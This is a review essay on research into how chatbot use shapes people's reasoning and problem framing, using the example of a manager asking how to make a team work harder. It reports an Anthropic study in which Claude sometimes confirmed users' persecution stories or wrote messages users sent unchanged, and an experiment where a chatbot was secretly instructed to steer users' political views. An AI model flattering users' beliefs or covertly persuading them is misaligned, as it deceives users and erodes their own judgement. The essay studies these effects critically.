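A manager might ask a chatbot how to get a team to work harder and get ten suggestions. The manager could then stop thinking too early, either by adopting a suggestion without checking whether it would work, or by checking all ten carefully but never asking whether the team's effort is the problem. Vallor and Hila give reasons to expect both. Researchers have mostly looked for the first, because wrong answers are easier to count than unasked questions. Most of their studies therefore measure accuracy, effort or memory, and only a few come close to measuring framing.

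### Answers that were wrong on purpose

When a user agrees with a chatbot that is right, the agreement doesn't show whether the user checked the answer. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) therefore made a chatbot give wrong answers about half the time. Participants solved seven puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. For example, a cup and saucer cost £11 together, and the cup costs £10 more than the saucer. The saucer costs 50p, but many people say £1, which would make the cup £11 and the pair £12.

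In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o inside the survey. For each puzzle, hidden instructions randomly made GPT-4o give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones.

People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with a chatbot got 71.0 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. Chatbot users were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people working alone. Those who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident.

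Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, or adopting an AI's answer as one's own with little scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where someone hands over a narrow task, such as long division, but stays in charge of the reasoning. Across their three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73 percent of the time, which Shaw and Nave class as surrender. Another 20 percent of the time, people overrode the chatbot and got the puzzle right, which the researchers class as offloading. In the other 7 percent of cases, people rejected its answer but gave a different wrong one.

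These labels describe how people thought, but the data record only what they answered. Someone who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing is counted as having surrendered. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people are tempted to give anyway. More than half of the answers given without a chatbot were wrong, so many people who "followed" the chatbot would probably have given the same answer alone.

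The random assignment makes it possible to estimate how much harm the wrong answers did. They lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points over all the puzzles, but people consulted the chatbot on only 52.8 percent of them. If an unopened chat window did no harm, the whole loss came from those consultations:

14.3 ÷ 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

Wrong advice therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 27 per hundred consultations. This effect is large, but much smaller than one might infer from the 80 percent figure.

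### What made people more selective

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit made people less accurate, with or without the chatbot's help, but it didn't reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. Participants followed 72 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers with the time limit and 75 percent without it.

A third experiment, with 450 people, had more success. Some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent in the control group. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become better at telling the two apart.

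Because the experiment combined money with feedback, it can't show which of them helped. Feedback may have mattered more, since it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. The manager gets no such feedback, so if the bonus scheme fails, they may conclude that the bonus was too small.

Across the three experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to go along with wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who said they enjoyed hard thinking, were less likely to.

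What people hear about a model may matter too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people used one of six models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or not flattering enough. When they made up humorous acronyms, people with the flattering description submitted text about twice as close to the model's wording as people with the unflattering one. But the people with flattering descriptions were also using weaker models on average, which may explain part of the difference. (The paper calls these descriptions "framing", but they frame the model and not the user's problem.)

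### Saying "I don't know"

Examining a problem includes noticing when one doesn't know enough to solve it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI, but the advice was nearly always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that people seldom write about online.

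In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the percentage of questions that people declined to answer.

| Experiment | People | No AI | AI | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live AI | 314 | 36 | 6 | – | – |
| Prepared wrong answers | 310 | 44 | 3 | – | – |
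| Confidence also rated | 812 | 17 | 1 | 21 | 2 |
| Reminder of the stakes each time | 843 | 32 | 2 | 41 | 8 |
| Advice shown automatically | 853 | 35 | 1 | 39 | 7 |

The effect was large and appeared in every version. It was just as strong when the advice appeared without people asking for it, as AI summaries do above search results. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with no money at stake rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without, although they answered correctly 10 percent of the time with AI and 28 percent without. Having money at stake made people consult the AI less and answer more accurately, but it did little to make them say "I don't know" more often.

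Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether relying on advice is sensible depends on what a person could have known at the time. They chose the model Step 3.5 Flash because it failed these questions. When they tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest question wrong but were often right on the others. People who were used to good answers from chatbots had some reason to expect another one. With equal amounts to win and lose, answering is better than declining whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

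Declining to answer is also different from questioning the problem. A person who says "I don't know" still accepts that they should be trying to find out the colour of the uniform. The experiment shows that having an answer available makes people more willing to commit to one. This could also make the manager less likely to pause and reconsider, but the experiment didn't test whether people notice a faulty question, because none of its questions were faulty.

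### Relying on a source that is usually right

Shaw and Nave's results can also be used to work out when consulting a chatbot pays. By the same calculation as before, correct advice added about 46 correct answers per hundred consultations, while wrong advice cost 27. If the chatbot is right with probability *p*, consulting it helps on average when

46*p* > 27(1 − *p*),

which means when *p* is above about 0.37. Even their chatbot, wrong half the time, left people slightly better off, with an average of 51 percent correct compared with 46 percent for those working alone. For a chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time, the gain would be about 42 points per consultation. Current models solve puzzles this simple almost every time, so someone who copies the answer will usually do better than someone who insists on working alone.

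In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw says that cognitive surrender doesn't make using AI irrational, and that the issue is knowing when AI is helping you think and when it is "quietly doing the ...".

Failing to check is a fault mainly when a person has some reason for doubt and an easy way to resolve it. Anyone can test the £1 answer for the saucer with one addition, but checking the colour of a uniform in a half-remembered film would mean watching the film again. Someone using a chatbot to learn also has a reason to work through the problem even when the answer is certain to be right.

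A chatbot's accuracy is a reason to trust its answers, but a much weaker reason to think the user asked the right question. A manager who asks a model what motivates staff could be wrong to think that motivation is the problem, even if the model is right 99 times in 100. More accurate models could even make this mistake more common, because a wrong answer sometimes prompts people to reconsider the whole problem, though no experiment has tested this.

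*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) suggests why generative AI reduced what mathematics students retained, although calculators and search engines had not. A calculator does the arithmetic but leaves the student to decide what to calculate, while a chatbot can do both. This explanation is plausible and, unusually, concerns who sets up the problem, but study time and later knowledge are indirect evidence for it.

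### Chatbots compared with web search

Someone who searches the web has to choose sources and combine what they find, and may come across writers who see the problem differently. In *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments, with 10,462 people in all, on what people lose when a chatbot does this work for them.

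*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several studies. In the first, 1,104 people used either Google or ChatGPT to learn how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for a friend. In the second, 1,979 people typed a single query and received the same results as either linked websites or a chatbot-style summary. The third compared ordinary Google results with Google's AI Overview, so the company and the search page stayed the same.

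People who learned from AI summaries instead of web searches spent less time learning, said they had learned less, and put less thought into their advice. Their advice was shorter and had less original content. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 other people who rated advice without knowing its source found the summary-based advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy. Adding web links to the summaries didn't remove the difference, and Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that the pattern held in all the experiments.

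This is good evidence that people do less work when they are given a ready-made summary. It is weaker evidence about how much they know, because Melumad and Yun inferred depth of knowledge from people's own reports and the advice they wrote, and people who spend less time writing tend to write down less of what they know. The participants' pay also didn't depend on the quality of their advice. Of these measures, the content of the advice is closest to framing, because it shows which considerations people thought worth passing on. But everyone started with the same question, and the results don't show whether anyone thought of other questions, such as whether the friend's garden got any sun.

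Evidence on memory is mixed. *Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people wrote short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles. Half used the web, and half used a small chatbot called Phi-3, with the option of checking its answers online. The groups differed in effort and workload but did equally well on a surprise memory test about half an hour later. With 30 people in each group, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if *d* was at least about 0.72, so the chatbot could still have caused a moderate loss. Memory also varied with how people used their tool, including whether they verified its answers.

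Marois and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Stadler and others that is closer to the manager's situation. Participants made a recommendation about nanoparticles in sunscreen, an unsettled issue with evidence on both sides. ChatGPT users found the task less demanding than Google users did, but gave weaker reasoning for their recommendations. A disputed question requires people to decide which facts matter, whereas they can remember facts about sea turtles equally well from either source.

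### What office workers report

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who use generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each example, they said whether they had thought critically and whether the AI had increased or reduced the effort this took. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

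They also said they spent less effort on gathering information and producing text, and more on checking the AI's output, fitting it to their needs and overseeing the task. Time pressure and unfamiliar subjects made them less likely to check the output.

This is a survey, so it can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may trust AI most on routine tasks, which need little thought anyway. They also can't report an assumption they failed to notice. But Lee and colleagues note that a worker who uses an AI's text unchanged may have thought hard before deciding to leave it alone.

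The workers counted setting clear goals and refining their requests as critical thinking, and both are part of framing a problem. Some may therefore have thought more about what they wanted because they had to explain it to a chatbot. But the survey measured whether people felt they were thinking critically. A manager could also write a clear request for ways to motivate a team without questioning whether the team needs motivation.

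### Brain activity during essay writing

The best-known study in this area is also one of the weakest. In 2025, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT split 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool. Electrodes on the participants' scalps recorded brain activity over three sessions. Eighteen participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and those who had used no tool wrote with ChatGPT. The researchers reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them.

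Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, calculate that a study of this design needs about 159 people to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. They also object that some comparisons between essay topics rested on only two to four essays per group. They add that the original paper mentions up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings but doesn't make clear how it corrected for chance findings, and that it reports one result of the fourth session in opposite directions in different places.

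Even perfect recordings would be hard to interpret because, as Stanković and colleagues point out, lower connectivity could reflect a different strategy or less motivation rather than less engagement with the task. The difficulty with quoting is easier to explain, since people are bound to remember sentences they wrote better than sentences they pasted in, but it is weak evidence of whether they understood the argument. The search engine group quoted about as well as the group with no tool, which counts against the idea that any outside help weakens thinking.

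The reported results don't show whether ChatGPT users took a narrower view of their essay topics. Kosmyna and colleagues asked participants about their arguments, which might have helped answer this, but, according to Stanković and colleagues, didn't report the answers.

### Real conversations with Claude

Experiments can't show how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary life. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. They searched for conversations that might leave someone less able to run their own life by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions.

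After software had filtered out purely technical conversations, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. If a user feared a rare disease because of common symptoms, for example, a reply that listed other causes and suggested seeing a doctor would rate "none", while one that simply confirmed the diagnosis would rate "severe". The researchers compared the model's ratings with human ones to validate them. Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

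| Potential distortion | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 50 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The rates were highest for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 9.5 percent, and close to zero for software development. In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' persecution stories or wrote romantic messages that people seem to have sent word for word. Some users later regretted sending them, often with remarks like "it wasn't me". Mostly, though, Claude had told users what to do because they asked, without pushing them.

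Rare events are hard to count with an imperfect classifier. A rate of 1 in 1,300 is about 1,150 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly rated, hypothetically, one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,150 would be false alarms. The classifier could also miss real cases, so the true rate might be higher or lower.

The severity ratings also measure only the potential for harm. Researchers can't tell from a chat log what the user believed beforehand, whether they asked a friend afterwards, or what they would have done without Claude. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as harmful in itself, since a person can reasonably follow advice that fits the facts and their own values. Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Their ratings fell below average where they seemed to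 have acted on distorted value judgements or on Claude's scripts, but stayed high where they had adopted and acted on false beliefs.

One of the three categories overlaps with framing. In Anthropic's example, a person thinking of leaving a job starts to weigh titles and pay above the creative work they really care about. That would be a change in which considerations count, much like the shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured. But the classifier looked for people handing moral and personal judgements over to Claude, which is different from a change in what they care about, and either can happen without the other.

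The manager's conversation would probably be rated "none" in all three categories, even if the real problem is the scheduling tool. The manager asks a practical question, and Claude gives ten accurate suggestions without flattering the manager or telling the manager what to value.

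## Does working with a chatbot narrow or widen how people formulate problems?

A chatbot can lead people to consider a wider range of solutions without broadening how they see the problem. To tell whether their view of the problem has also widened, researchers have to look at the questions people ask, the assumptions they notice and the other ways they consider framing the problem.

### Designers looking for a new framing

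Designers often have to work out what a problem is about before they can solve it. If office workers complain about slow lifts, and faster ones would be unsafe, a designer might decide that the real problem is a boring wait and improve the waiting area. *No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps people do this. The study gave 280 people with design experience one of three problems, such as an office that had grown too big to agree on where to have lunch together. Participants had to say what else the problem could be about and what solutions might follow. One participant treated lunch as a game, with points for joining outings and voting on where to go next.

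Some participants worked alone, while others used GPT-4o in one of three ways: chatting freely, pressing a button for ready-made framings, or following a nine-step method that included listing the people affected and their points of view. Fifteen participants who understood reframing well then rated other people's framings without knowing who had used AI.

People who used AI did not produce framings that were rated significantly more novel or useful, however they used it, though some said it had helped them examine the problem. Of the 218 AI users, 93 reported trouble building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. One complained that the AI didn't understand why lunch mattered to people or why they would want to keep it casual.

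Shin and colleagues conclude that AI has no benefit for reframing, which is too strong. With 62 people working alone and 218 using AI, they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if *d* was at least about

2.8 × √(1/62 + 1/218) ≈ 0.40.

Each framing also received only about two ratings on average, which makes a real difference harder to detect. The researchers excluded people who had access to AI but didn't use it, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

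The paper also reports that AI increased the gap between experts and novices. Among AI users, the experts' framings were 12.5 percent more novel than the novices'. Among people working alone, the gap was not significant, but that group had only 18 experts, so it is unclear whether AI caused the difference.

For the manager, the main limitation is that all the designers were told to look for a new framing, so the experiment can't show whether a chatbot makes people more or less likely to look for one without being told to.

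The evidence of narrowing is stronger for the solutions people come up with. Designers use the term "design fixation" for sticking to a limited set of ideas without realising it. *FocusGen* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI image generators increased fixation compared with traditional sources of inspiration, and people had fewer and less varied ideas. Shin and colleagues suggest that people may fixate on AI output because it looks finished. A chatbot's neat list of ten ways to motivate staff also looks finished and might have the same effect, but a picture of a product is different enough from a view of a problem that the result may not carry over.

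When people ask for help with a research question, AI may only make their existing question more specific. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026), a report on a graduate software engineering course, describes a group that wanted to know the state of the art of AI in people management. The model suggested asking which topics, contexts and patterns of use the literature reported between 2020 and 2025. This version is easier to answer and check, but it is nearly the same question. Students could also request several versions and compare them. According to the report, this made the class more exploratory, though there was no comparison class.

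### Thinking first and asking later

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested whether the timing of chatbot use matters. They asked 393 people to imagine being on a city council and to write an essay on whether to accept an offer from a company that had contaminated the water. The company would address the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some of them untrustworthy or irrelevant. Essays earned points for valid arguments, citing documents and judging how far to trust them, and lost points for errors, repetition and invented facts.

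The researchers randomly varied how long people had (10 or 30 minutes) and when they could use a GPT-4o chatbot. The table shows the average essay scores and, for the 30-minute essays, the average number of arguments for the side each person argued more and for the other side. If *T* is the average total number of arguments and *D* is the average gap between the two sides, these two averages are (*T* + *D*) ÷ 2 and (*T* − *D*) ÷ 2, assuming every argument counts for one side or the other.

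| Chatbot available | Score, 10 minutes | Score, 30 minutes | Arguments, main side | Arguments, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

People who were short of time did better when they had the chatbot from the start, but among those given 30 minutes, people who started without it scored higher. This reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, although no two of the 30-minute scores differed significantly from each other.

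People who got the chatbot late were significantly less one-sided than people who never had it. Zhi and colleagues compared their essays from just before the chatbot became available with the final versions, and found that eight people who had argued only against the offer added an average of 2.2 arguments in its favour, which had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who had the chatbot throughout were also less one-sided than those without it, but mostly because they made fewer arguments for their own side.

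Extra time also helped people who started without the chatbot find arguments it had not given them. Those with late access made 1.8 more such arguments in 30 minutes than in 10, while those with early access made only 0.3 more. Both groups had 20 minutes without the chatbot in the 30-minute version, so people seem to have gained less from working alone after they had read its answers.

So a chatbot can lead people to consider more arguments, though the gain in this study was only about half an argument per essay. Everyone answered the same question, whether to accept the offer, and the scores don't show whether anyone thought of a third option, such as demanding a better offer.

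*Timing Matters* (2025), a study of writers, suggests that using a model too early may set people on a fixed path before they have explored. It recommends that AI tools ask for people's own ideas first and begin with fragments instead of complete solutions.

### Advice against common biases

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British consultancy, studied 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States to test whether AI protects people from well-known biases. One group worked without AI, a second could consult Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third had to consult it before answering, and a fourth had to consult a version that asked questions instead of giving answers.

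Each test compared people who read slightly different versions of a story:

- **Sunk costs.** A club organiser has booked a hotel room for a meeting when a library offers a better one free. Half the participants read that they had already paid £300, and the others that they had paid a £30 deposit. The effect is how many more people kept the hotel after paying £300.
- **Outcome bias.** A taxi driver takes the more reliable of two routes to the airport, and the passenger either catches the flight or misses it. The effect is how many more people chose the less reliable route next time if the passenger had missed the flight.
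- **Anchoring.** Participants saw a random number, 100 or 50,000, before estimating how many babies are born in the United States each day. The effect is the difference between the typical estimates. (The answer is about 9,900.)
- **Decoy.** Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a dearer bundle of print and online. Half also saw a print-only subscription at the bundle's price. The effect is how many fewer people chose the cheap one when this decoy was present.

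The table leaves out people who could choose whether to consult the AI. All effects are in percentage points except anchoring, which is in births per day.

| Effect | No AI | Had to consult AI | Had to consult questioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Anchoring | 24,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Decoy | 10 | 30 | 17 |

Ordinary AI advice significantly reduced the first three effects but tripled the decoy effect. When there was no decoy, the AI could warn that the bundle's price was meant to mislead, which pushed people towards the cheap subscription. When there was a decoy, the AI could point it out and still recommend the bundle as the most logical choice, so recognising a bias by name evidently did not keep the model from giving biased advice.

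People using AI may have appeared less swayed by sunk costs and random numbers, which shouldn't count, because they copied its answers rather than because it helped them frame the decisions. The AI had told them that the library was the better choice. Afterwards, BIT took the AI away and asked about gym classes and a cinema ticket. People who had used AI were no less prone to decoys or sunk costs than people who had not. It therefore seems likely that they had mostly taken the AI's advice without learning to set up such choices differently.

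The hotel story isn't a clean test of sunk costs either. People who had paid only a deposit still owed £270 if they kept the room, while the others owed nothing more, so the first group had a better reason to leave.

Only 70 percent of participants who had to consult the AI and 65 percent of those with the questioning version finished, compared with 94 percent of those without AI. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, these dropouts could greatly weaken or even reverse some of the results.

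### A chatbot that disagrees

A chatbot that disagrees with people might push them to reconsider a problem when one that agrees would not. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps environmental protection. One version of the chatbot always opposed the student's view, another always reinforced it, and a third gave an argument on each side. All three ran on GPT-3.5, an old model.

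After talking to the opposing chatbot, 16 of 27 students (59 percent) changed their stated position, counting those who became unsure. So did 9 of 29 (31 percent) with the balanced chatbot and 9 of 27 (33 percent) with the reinforcing one. The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. The paper is inconsistent about whether the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was too, but the same test applied to these counts gives *p* ≈ 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Since a third of students changed position even when the chatbot agreed with them, much of the change had little to do with disagreement.

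Students trusted the opposing chatbot least, although they often described its reasoning as strong. They then discussed the topic with a person. When describing that person afterward, students who had faced the opposing chatbot tended to comment on the quality of the arguments, while those whose chatbot had agreed with them tended to comment on friendliness. This hints that the chatbots changed what students paid attention to.

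However, none of the three chatbots questioned the topic itself. A student could switch from yes to no without asking what kind of growth or which part of the environment was at issue. In the manager's case, an opposing chatbot might argue that the team already works hard enough. That would at least bring the manager closer to asking what else is wrong, although the manager might dismiss a chatbot that disagrees with everything.

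### Chatbots that ask questions

Researchers have built chatbots that answer a question with another question, as teachers often do. In *Analyzing Undergraduate Problem-Solving in Physics Through Interaction With an AI Chatbot*, Hashmi and Rebello (2025) used one with 150 first-year students who had to work out whether a human cannonball would clear a 15-foot wall. The chatbot began with broad prompts such as "What is your approach?" and guided the students through the steps.

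At first, only 10 to 15 percent of the students asked a specific question, such as whether to use conservation of energy. By the fourth turn about 58 percent did, and by the last turn all of them did, although the paper's conclusion gives the final figure as 75 percent. The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of this change the chatbot caused. Students have less reason to say "I don't know how to start" once they have started, so any guided solution to a problem with several steps would probably produce a similar pattern.

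In *HelpCoach*, Jin, Peng and colleagues (2026) taught 40 college students how to ask a chatbot for help with web programming. Half also used a tool that detected vague questions and prompted them to name the concept they needed and the kind of help they wanted, such as an example or a hint. Compared with the other half, these students wrote more specific questions, even in their first drafts before the tool had intervened, and remembered more a week later (*d* = 1.10). With only 20 people in each group, the true effect on memory could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 1.8.

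Both studies measured how precise people's questions were, not how widely they explored the problem. A manager who asks "How do I structure a bonus for a warehouse team of twelve?" is more specific than one who asks "How do I get my team to work harder?", but also assumes that a bonus is the solution. A tool that rewarded specific questions might help the manager design a better bonus even if the team's effort wasn't the problem.

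The questioning version in BIT's trial comes closer to what the manager needs, because it was instructed to challenge assumptions with questions such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?" It did not significantly reduce any of the four effects in the table, and its only significant result was on a moral dilemma. People usually approve of switching a runaway train onto a track with one person to save five, but not of pushing a man in front of it to save them. The questioning AI reduced the gap between approval of the two acts from about 71 percentage points to 56. BIT suggests that the AI made people notice the similarities between the acts. This may be the trial's best sign of a changed framing, but it isn't clearly an improvement, because many philosophers think the two acts differ morally.

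Such general questions may not give people enough to work with, but tailored questions can fail too. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people judged an AI's answers about surgery, law and an invented language called Lojban. Some received a list of AI-generated questions to investigate, but they judged the answers no better overall. Experts thought only half of the questions marked high priority were likely to be useful.

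People also don't always want to answer a chatbot's questions. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared two chatbots for instructors, one that asked questions and one that wrote long explanations. Instructors wrote more to the one that asked questions and more often said it helped them learn. But some found it frustrating, including a new teacher who said, "I just want it to give me the solution."

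### What the manager could do differently

Thinking before asking the chatbot has the most direct experimental support of the possible remedies. The manager could list every explanation they can think of for the slow work, then ask the chatbot what is missing. If they have only ten minutes before a meeting, the results from Zhi and colleagues suggest asking straight away.

Users can also word their questions neutrally. For example, "Orders are going out late. What might explain it?" doesn't presuppose a lack of effort. The small models in *Framing QA* did much better on neutral questions than on ones that named a wrong answer. In the water experiment, one person who had already written an essay asked whether the city should accept or reject the offer, and got arguments on both sides. But this is only one example, and the experiment didn't compare wordings. People also have to notice their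 assumption before they can leave it out.

A request for rival framings doesn't require that. The manager could ask for four different accounts of what the problem might be, with a way to check each. Shin and colleagues' button for ready-made framings did something similar without improving the results, but their raters were looking for novelty. The manager needs a true explanation, even if it is as unoriginal as a faulty scheduling tool. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) suggests asking how an uninformed outsider would approach the problem, or having the model answer as a particular kind of person. The manager might ask for the view of a courier who collects the orders, though the paper warns that some personas work better than others.

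Finally, the manager could add an instruction to question premises to the chatbot's settings, so that it applies even when the manager forgets to ask. But BIT's results give little reason to expect much from a general instruction, and models that challenge everything can give useless or unkind answers. It may work better to ask for the one assumption that would most change the advice if it were false, though that is a guess.

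The challenge itself need not take up much space. Here is a reply that accepts the premise of "How do I get my team to work harder?":

> Set a clear weekly target and thank people when they meet it. If you offer a bonus, tie it to finished orders, not hours. Before you announce anything, ask five people which reward they would like best.

And here is one that differs only in its last sentence:

> I'd set a clear weekly target and thank people when they meet it. If you offer a bonus, I'd tie it to finished orders, not hours. Before announcing anything, I'd trace five late orders to see whether lack of effort delayed them.

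Both replies accept the manager's goal and give the same advice about targets and bonuses. The second also lets the manager check the assumption about effort in an afternoon, and a tool that loses orders would probably be among the five. The first could still lead the manager to the faulty tool by luck, if one of the employees said the best reward would be working software.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

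The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should help users make their own best decisions. It says they should avoid steering people with an agenda, but should also clarify assumptions and give critical feedback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) say that an update on August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The manager's assumption about effort would count as unsupported.

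Anthropic's constitution for Claude also bears on the manager's request. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to look for the goal behind a request, to avoid flattery, and to support people's ability to think for themselves. They accept that people will rely on Claude, as long as those people would approve of doing so if they thought about it. A manager who wants orders to go out on time would presumably approve of a sentence about late orders.

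Neither company's rules require a model to challenge every doubtful premise, and it is hard to say how often the models follow the rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the models in the company's products "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own compliance test, which uses GPT-5 Thinking to grade models' responses in 596 short conversations covering 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent.

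These scores don't include a separate result for questioning premises. The test has fewer than three conversations for each part of the Model Spec, so a model that always broke one particular rule would lose only about half a percentage point. The test came out in March 2026, before the update on premises, and Guo and Wolfe say it mostly covers simple everyday situations.

The closest evidence about Claude is the website test by Klem and Peters, but its framing score counts both sensible and careless acceptance.

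A better test would use pairs of requests. In one, the manager only asks how to get the team to work harder. In the other, the manager adds that the orders, software and staffing have been checked. A model that follows these rules well should usually raise the possibility of another cause in the first case and go straight to the advice in the second.

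## Do the effects last, and do they make people think alike?

Researchers have to measure how long a chatbot's effect on people lasts separately from how similarly it makes them think. A chatbot could change how managers see a problem for years without making them more alike, since conversations could leave one of them keener on bonuses and another keener on flexible hours. Managers could also give very similar answers while they have the chatbot open, then go back to their own ideas when they close it.

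### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could gradually change people's opinions in everyday use. The 3,160 participants, all registered voters, first spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used the chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some of them also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

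The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with the covert arguments and 21 with the open conversation. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance, and the 0.034 shift is only just statistically significant.

One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the covert group never encountered it at all, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to the site. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect on those who met it because of the experiment was about

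0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so rarity doesn't explain everything. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect as soon as it ended, but measured the covert chatbot's effect when some of its arguments were weeks old. In a separate test, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Attitudes shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

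Small shifts could add up if they fade slowly enough. Suppose a weekly conversation moves someone by *s*, and a fraction *r* of any shift survives each week. The total then approaches

*s* + *rs* + *r*²*s* + … = *s* ÷ (1 − *r*).

The social media result implies that about 84 percent of the effect remained from one week to the next, so weekly conversations could in theory build up to six times the effect of one. But this assumes that each conversation works as well as the first, and Velez and colleagues saw no clear growth in their weekly surveys. The shift in value priorities that Rahman and colleagues measured would hardly build up at all, because it had disappeared by the next dilemma.

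These are all measures of opinion. A chatbot that argues against basic income might still lead people to think of it whenever they think about jobs. Questions about support for the policy can't detect that change of framing.

The same is true of *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, which reports a longer-lasting effect. In that study, conversations about issues such as housing and immigration left people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days. Lower confidence may make people more willing to look at an issue differently, but it may also have no such effect.

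### Following people's thinking for weeks

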